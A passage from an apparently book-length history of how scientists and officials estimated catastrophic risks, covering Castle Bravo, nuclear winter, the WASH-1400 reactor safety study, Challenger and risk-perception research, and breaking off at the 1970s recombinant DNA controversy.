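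The error came from the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. A neutron that hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the lighter form of lithium, produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers wrongly assumed would contribute almost nothing. A fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than they expected, and the extra fusion released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

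Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The exposure resulted from both the size of the explosion and the wind, which carried the fallout towards inhabited islands.

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition deliberately overestimated the reaction they could not measure. Bravo's designers had not established how much a different reaction would contribute, but in effect they assumed it would contribute nothing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments applies here, because care with the rest of the calculation could not make up for the missing reaction.

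The ignition estimate had a much larger margin for error than the forecasts for Bravo. Bravo released roughly 700 times as much energy as the Trinity bomb, but igniting the air would have taken more than 100,000 times as much energy as Bravo released. An error of two or three times can ruin a forecast of a bomb's yield or of where its fallout will land, but it hardly affects the conclusion that the air would not ignite.

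### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Doomsday Clock

The Bravo test made fallout a public issue. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The other nine signatories included Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany had failed to build a bomb, and Percy Bridgman, who had asked Hans Bethe whether a bomb might ignite the sea. The signatories wrote that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race", with a few people dying at once and the rest dying slowly from radioactive particles.

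The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 gave no probability and did not claim that extinction was certain. It reported that experts thought extinction was possible, that nobody could rule it out, and that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest. This was a fair summary at the time, because nobody had a reliable estimate of how far the fallout from a large war would spread or how many people it would kill. Most later studies have concluded that fallout alone would not kill everyone.

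The best-known warning of the period is the Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. Einstein, Oppenheimer and other scientists had founded the magazine two years earlier. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight largely because it looked right. The editors moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, and to two in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear devices. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, the Clock stood at 17 minutes, the furthest it has ever been from midnight.

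In January 2026 the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock forward four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest setting so far (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). The board's nuclear reasons included three military conflicts in 2025 that each risked escalating. It also cited climate change, AI and disinformation.

The Clock expresses a group's opinion of whether leaders are making the world safer or more dangerous. Nobody can convert it into a probability. Seven minutes does not mean twice the risk of fourteen, and midnight stands for extreme danger rather than a predicted event. Settings from different decades are not comparable either, because the 1953 editors were thinking only about nuclear war. The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles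 in Cuba and the United States blockaded the island. The crisis was over within two weeks, before a magazine could have responded. Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

### The missile gap and the test ban

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies could not count Soviet missiles, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could build. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

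By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had helped reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The actual number was probably smaller, and the gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's government nevertheless went ahead with a large build-up that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union responded with its own. Fear of falling behind had also driven the wartime bomb project, although Germany was not close to a weapon. In both cases, officials lacked good information and assumed that their rival was doing as much as it could. That assumption is sensible if the only aim is to avoid being surprised, but when both sides make it, each build-up seems to confirm the other side's fears.

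The United States and the Soviet Union did manage to limit nuclear testing. From 1958 to 1961 they observed an informal moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended with a series of very large explosions. Talks on banning all tests then stalled over underground ones, which are hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans insisted on seven. After the Cuban crisis the negotiators left underground tests out of the proposed ban, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

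Los Alamos National Laboratory counts the outcry over Bravo among the causes of the treaty. The treaty worked because each side could monitor the other's compliance from outside its borders, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949. It ended most of the fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing above ground for years. It did not slow the arms race much, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground.

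### What the American public expected

Pollsters began asking Americans about the atomic bomb within days of Hiroshima. Hazel Erskine collected the early results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1963. Kramer, Kalick and Milburn assembled a series from 1945 to 1982 in the *Journal of Social Issues* and found that people had become more doubtful about surviving a nuclear war. *Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble, added a large survey from the last years of the Cold War.

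| Date | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Approve of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities? | 85% approved |
| 1955 | Would an all-out atomic or hydrogen war destroy mankind? | 27% said yes |
| Spring 1957 | Should the US stop tests if all other nations, including Russia, agree to? | 63% said yes |
| September 1963 | Approve of the test ban treaty? | about 80% approved |
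| May 1982 | Favour a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers? | 72% in favour |
| 1984 | Is it uncertain that life on Earth would continue after a nuclear war? | 83% agreed |
| 1984 | Is all-out nuclear war likely within ten years? | 38% said yes |

The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that in October 1945 nearly 70% of Americans thought nobody should ever use atomic weapons again. If that figure and the August one are both right, at least half the public approved of bombing Japan but opposed any further use of atomic weapons.

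The most striking change is the rise from 27% in 1955 to 83% in 1984. Some of it comes from the different wording of the two questions, since someone can doubt that life would continue without being convinced that everyone would die. But much of it probably reflects a public that grew more pessimistic as the danger grew. In 1955 the Soviet Union had few bombs and few ways of delivering them, whereas by 1984 the two superpowers had more than 50,000 warheads between them.

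Support for arms control depended heavily on what the other side would do. In 1982, 72% favoured a freeze, but only a minority did when pollsters described one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger. People could think nuclear war quite likely and still refuse to accept a disadvantage to prevent it, much as Truman had.

Fear also led to action only intermittently. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes cycles of public activism and passivity, with a long quiet period from 1963 to the late 1970s. The arsenals grew enormously in those years, but the test ban had moved most explosions underground, where people no longer saw them or worried about their fallout. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, by Smith, calls the crisis the closest the world has come to a nuclear world war, yet even then polls showed a great deal of worry but little sign of panic. By the early 1980s,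 when U.S.-Soviet relations had worsened and the freeze movement was holding large street protests, the public was afraid again.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that forty years of studies of nuclear war had dealt with blast, heat, fallout and damage to the ozone layer but had overlooked the smoke from burning cities and forests. On 23 December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a calculation of the smoke's consequences in *Science*.

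They began with a war, usually one of several thousand megatons, and estimated the area that would burn and the fuel in it. From that they worked out how much smoke would rise into the atmosphere and how much of it rain would wash out. They then calculated how much sunlight the rest would block. The key quantity is the optical depth, *τ*, and the fraction of direct sunlight that gets through is

*e*^(−*τ*).

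If 200 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, there would be about 0.8 grams above each square metre. If each gram blocks about 5 square metres of light, the optical depth, *τ*, is about 4 and only 2% of direct sunlight reaches the ground. With half as much smoke, *τ* is about 2 and 14% gets through, seven times as much. Modest differences in estimates of how much fuel burns or how much smoke rain removes can therefore lead to large differences in how dark it is predicted to get.

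Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the smoky air warms while the ground cools. TTAPS found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might bring months of freezing weather. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

The TTAPS model was clearly limited because it represented the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds, seasons or heat from the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model that included them. In their simulations, summer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes fell by more than 10 °C, which would still ruin harvests but was far less severe than a deep freeze. Thompson and Schneider judged the apocalyptic version of the theory to have "a vanishingly low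 level of probability", and some commentators began to speak of a nuclear autumn.

Politics affected the argument on both sides. Sagan had described the findings in a Sunday magazine, *Parade*, two months before the *Science* paper appeared, and used them to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Several prominent critics, including Edward Teller, had spent their careers designing or defending those arsenals. The first temperature estimates were too pessimistic, and there was good reason to suspect this at the time because they came from a single-column model. But TTAPS had stated the model's limits and correctly identified an effect that official studies had missed for decades.

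Later studies challenged the 1986 results. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, and found that the world would cool by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years. In the simulation, sunlight heated the soot and lifted it into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it stayed far longer than in earlier models. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that famine caused by the soot from a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, though neither study's figures imply human extinction.

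The main dispute today is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos who simulated a burning city in 2018 found that most of the smoke stayed low. Robock's group replied that the simulation used too little fuel and too weak a fire. Nobody can settle this by experiment. The 1991 oil fires in Kuwait produced a great deal of smoke that stayed in the lower atmosphere, contrary to what Sagan had feared, but burning oil wells are a poor substitute for a burning city. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fuel in modern cities to the effect on crops. The United Nations has since appointed an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027.

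## Nuclear power, the Space Shuttle and the study of risk perception, 1957–1986

Arguments over nuclear power and the Space Shuttle produced the main tools for studying how experts estimate the risk of rare disasters and why the public often disagrees with them, although neither technology could threaten human survival. A reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3–5% of the uranium in its fuel is the kind that weapons need. The worst accident that American analysts described in the 1970s would have killed tens of thousands of people, mostly through cancers that developed over decades.

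### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Congress was considering a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory replied that a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the probability and arrived at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

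In 1972 the AEC began a more thorough study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people worked on it over three years. Some officials hoped it would prove that reactors were safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own online history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The NRC took over from the AEC in January 1975 and published the final report that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Most people know it by its report number, WASH-1400.

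Rasmussen's team could not estimate the rate of meltdowns by counting them, because American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. To estimate a lower rate, the team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller failures.

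It used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. Most branches end harmlessly, but a few end with the reactor core melting. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, the team drew a fault tree, which traces the failure back to broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes. Engineers had data on many of these small failures. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that accident, and adding the results for all the branches that end in a meltdown gives the total probability of a meltdown.

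The team then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

| Event | Estimated probability per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt at a given reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| Core melt at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 200 |
| Accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths, 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a given person living near a reactor | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

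The team put the chance of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American town or city at one in a million a year as well. By comparison, an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident was about 1 in 4,000.

These comparisons counted only people who would die within about a year of an accident. The worst case, which the team thought had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year, would cause 3,300 such deaths. *All About Meltdowns*, by CCNR, a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power, points out that the same accident would also cause 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years. The comparison with meteorites therefore left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the worst case.

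### Common-cause failure and the Lewis review

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail 1 time in 100 when someone needs them. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut or a fire. The chance of such an event is 0.001, and each pump fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The chance of losing both is

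0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011, or about 1 in 1,000.

The first calculation understates the risk by a factor of about ten, although it uses the correct failure rate for each pump. Adding a third pump hardly helps if the same event would disable it too. The chance of losing all three would be 1 in a million if they failed independently, but with the common cause it is still about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a real case occurred while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work. On 22 March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire burned through cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. The operators used a small pump meant for another purpose to add water to the reactor, and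 shut it down safely.

In 1977, after complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but doubted that the study had fully accounted for common causes of failure. Rasmussen's team had examined only the event trees that seemed reasonably likely to lead to a meltdown, but a fire or an earthquake might make one of the discarded trees much more likely.

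The reviewers also criticised an appendix that put the chance of a meltdown, given the Browns Ferry fire, at 1 in 300. Four of the reactor's pressure-relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The appendix treated the failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner. The reviewers wrote that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

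Their point is also relevant to whether analysts should count near misses. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because chance decided where it fell, but most cars that pass within five feet of each other on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering. An analyst needs to know how much of an event was due to chance before using it to estimate the probability of something worse.

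The group could not say whether WASH-1400 had put the overall risk too high or too low. The study had probably underestimated operators' ability to rescue a damaged reactor, but it might also have missed ways they could cause an accident. The group was sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

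Some of the study's defenders accepted this criticism. The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the average risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. According to the NRC, the regulators' own staff had also reviewed the 1974 draft and thought its accident probabilities "generally too conservative", meaning too pessimistic.

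In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which Lewis's group had found soothing in tone and a poor description of the full report. The NRC also said, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It kept the method but told its staff to use it mainly to compare designs or accidents. WASH-1400 may not have underestimated the risk, but it claimed far more certainty than its data supported.

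### Three Mile Island and the later record

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and people nearby received very little radiation.

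Rasmussen's team had identified accidents like this one, which combine a routine disturbance, a small loss of coolant and human error, as an important part of the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. The study had been more useful as a guide to what might go wrong than as a source of probabilities. If the risk had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown by the time of the accident would have been only about 2%.

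The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the NRC later reviewed 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second.

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Its design was very different from those in WASH-1400, and it had no comparable containment building. About 30 people died within months, and a group of United Nations agencies and governments later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people might eventually die of cancer. In March 2011 a tsunami, one of the common causes Lewis's group had listed in 1978, flooded the backup power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, while more than 2,000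 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

Five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, excluding a few small or early plants. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the WASH-1400 estimate and at the upper end of its error range. The comparison is rough because the study covered only American designs of the early 1970s. Counting Fukushima as one accident rather than three would reduce the rate to about one per 7,000.

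### The risks people accept

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not have shown whether people should accept it. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to find out. He assumed that society had balanced risks and benefits reasonably well through trial and error, so past behaviour would show what people found acceptable. For activities such as flying, driving, hunting and skiing, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary benefit.

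Starr concluded that people accepted risks about a thousand times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. By these standards nuclear power looked easily safe enough. Starr had run a company that built reactors, but he did not think the question should be left to optimists. He wrote in a letter to a columnist that it should not be left to pessimists either, and he also warned against policies "drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain".

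His assumption is doubtful. People may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it or have no alternative. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues in Oregon asked people directly. In 1978 they published a study of 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the design in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and repeat it with a new sample.

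Each participant considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. They judged most of the 30 too risky, which counts against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit.

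Finally, they rated each activity on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntarily people take the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how much gut-level dread it causes. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces related measures with fewer underlying ones.

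Two factors accounted for most of the pattern. "Dread" risks are catastrophic, likely to be fatal and frightening to think about. "Unknown" risks are new, involuntary, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The original participants were not typical of the public, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors in 2013 among 83 Americans recruited online, and the ranking of risks had barely changed. Nuclear power ranked second, after handguns. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that the two factors describe average ratings of hazards well but explain much less well why one person worries more than another.

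### Public error or a wider idea of risk

In *Rating the risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how lay people and experts ranked risks. They questioned 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk assessors.

| Rank out of 30 (1 = riskiest) | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
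|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The public appeared to be wrong. Cars and cigarettes killed huge numbers of Americans every year, while nuclear power killed hardly any. The same researchers had found that people overestimate vivid causes of death, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimate common ones, such as strokes and diabetes. News reports and films about radiation could easily have led people to overestimate the danger of nuclear power in the same way.

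However, the League members and students knew that few people died from nuclear power. When asked how many deaths each activity caused in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30. They still ranked it the riskiest, whereas the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that lay people used "risk" more broadly, to include the possibility of a catastrophe, whether people had any control, and who would suffer.

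The participants thought a terrible accident could happen quite soon. About two in five thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the following year were particularly disastrous. A death toll of that size was within WASH-1400's worst case once cancers were included, so the participants and the experts disagreed less about how bad an accident could be than about how likely it was. The experts had better evidence about the likelihood, though Lewis's group had shown that the experts knew less than they claimed.

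Both interpretations are partly right. Anyone who thought a nuclear disaster likely in the next year was probably making a factual mistake. But someone who thinks one accident that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 accidents that kill one person each is making a value judgement, which can't be refuted with death rates. Ranking hazards by deaths in an average year is also a value judgement, and would put nuclear war at the bottom of the list for every year since 1945.

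### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the former secretary of state William Rogers, whose members included the physicist Richard Feynman.

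Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The engineers also disagreed with one another about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the engineers' lowest estimate.

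The managers also had evidence before the accident that their estimate was too optimistic. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 for a mature design, but that 1 in 1,000 was unattainable. NASA replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and NASA lost two of them, a rate of about 1 in 68.

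According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Rogers tried to persuade Feynman to tone down his criticism to protect NASA from budget cuts. Feynman threatened to resign from the commission, which then agreed to print his report as an appendix.

### Normalisation of deviance and normal accidents

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept the damage, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. It does not require anyone to break a rule or knowingly take a reckless gamble. Engineers investigate a problem that the design does not allow for, find a reason to think it is tolerable and record it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, so everyone comes to expect the damage. When worse damage appears, engineers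 compare it with the last accepted case instead of the original design.

Feynman's report gives the example of a flight on which hot gas had eaten a third of the way into an O-ring. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if the cut was three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. NASA also stopped treating cracks in the engines' turbine blades as failures, and counted only blades that broke completely.

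The main objection to Vaughan's account is that some people had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that the O-rings could cause a fatal disaster. The night before the launch, he and other engineers advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the Rogers Commission concluded that the company had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. On this view, Challenger was lost because managers under pressure ignored a warning. Vaughan replied that the same engineers had accepted the damage on earlier flights. Her theory helps explain why, by the night before the launch, the engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe, but it does less to explain why the managers gave in.

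Charles Perrow, another sociologist, had proposed a different mechanism in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity allows small failures to combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand at the time, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex and can fail in new ways themselves. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

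Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some organisations run such systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks and letting junior staff stop an operation. Perrow's theory is difficult to test, because "inevitable" could mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand. It also does not cover every disaster. Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, since engineers had understood the faulty part and warned about it.

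In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using the safety record of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighter aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, believing a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

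## Genetic engineering, from the 1974 moratorium to mirror bacteria

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments with genes. These experiments had not harmed anyone, and the technique behind them was about two years old. Biologists had to judge the risks of organisms that mostly did not exist yet, whereas the engineers who argued about reactors and space shuttles could study physical evidence such as stuck valves and scorched O-rings.

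### Gene splicing and the Berg letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that somebody has joined from two sources, often two species. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from their main chromosome. A biologist takes out some plasmids and uses the same enzyme to cut them open and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cut ends are sticky, so when the biologist mixes the two, some plasmids close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. The biologist then puts the plasmids back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide.

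When scientists put a frog gene into a bacterium, the added DNA is less than a thousandth of the total, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), a history by an official of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). But if the bacterium can read the new gene, it will make the protein that the gene codes for. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two biologists in California, first got a transplanted gene to work in another species in 1973, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. Companies later used the method to make human insulin.

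The alarm had begun two years earlier, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the controversy, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and then put off the experiment.

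Scientists had some evidence about SV40 because it had contaminated early polio vaccine. In January 1973 about a hundred of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and found no sign that the several million people who had received the virus were getting more cancer than others. Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, could not accept this, because the dead might be people who had no part in the research and would share none of the fame. Chauncey Starr had made a similar distinction between chosen and imposed risks in his 1969 article.

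That summer, after Boyer described the new method at another conference, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg chaired its committee. In the letter that resulted, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where their strain did not already have it
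- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They feared that *E. coli* would carry the new genes into people's intestines and pass them to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The result might be untreatable infections or more cancer. This would have been a public health disaster, perhaps a global one, but the letter did not mention extinction. The signatories also admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer, Cohen and Watson signed, so some signatories were halting their own work. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

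### Asilomar and the containment levels

The letter had also proposed an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose about 150 participants, of whom about 90 were American and nearly all were molecular biologists. Few knew much about epidemics. When one panel proposed detailed restrictions on work with plasmids, Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they had too little experience.

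The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public could take part, but the meeting did not formally discuss the letter. On the third evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if somebody fell ill, and that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

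The participants approved the organisers' provisional statement just after noon the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter that started the moratorium.

The final version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. Berg and his colleagues conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They thought most work could resume, but that some experiments were still too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying genes from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

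The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in mid-1976, with four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main features |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital's microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, never out of it |
| P4 | All work in airtight cabinets, through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |

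The guidelines added a separate scale of biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. At its lowest level, researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. Riskier work required a weakened version of K-12 that depended on nutrients rare in nature and could not tolerate sunlight or bile. The two kinds of containment mostly avoid the common-cause failures that worried reactor engineers, because a technician who drops a flask bypasses the airflow and the cabinets, but the spilled bacteria are still too weak to survive.

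### The Cambridge review board

The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded researchers, though other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded. Scientists had written nearly all of the guidelines, and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, people living near the laboratories wanted a say. In June 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council held public hearings on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. The council imposed a moratorium on P3 and P4 work and asked a board of residents to study the question.

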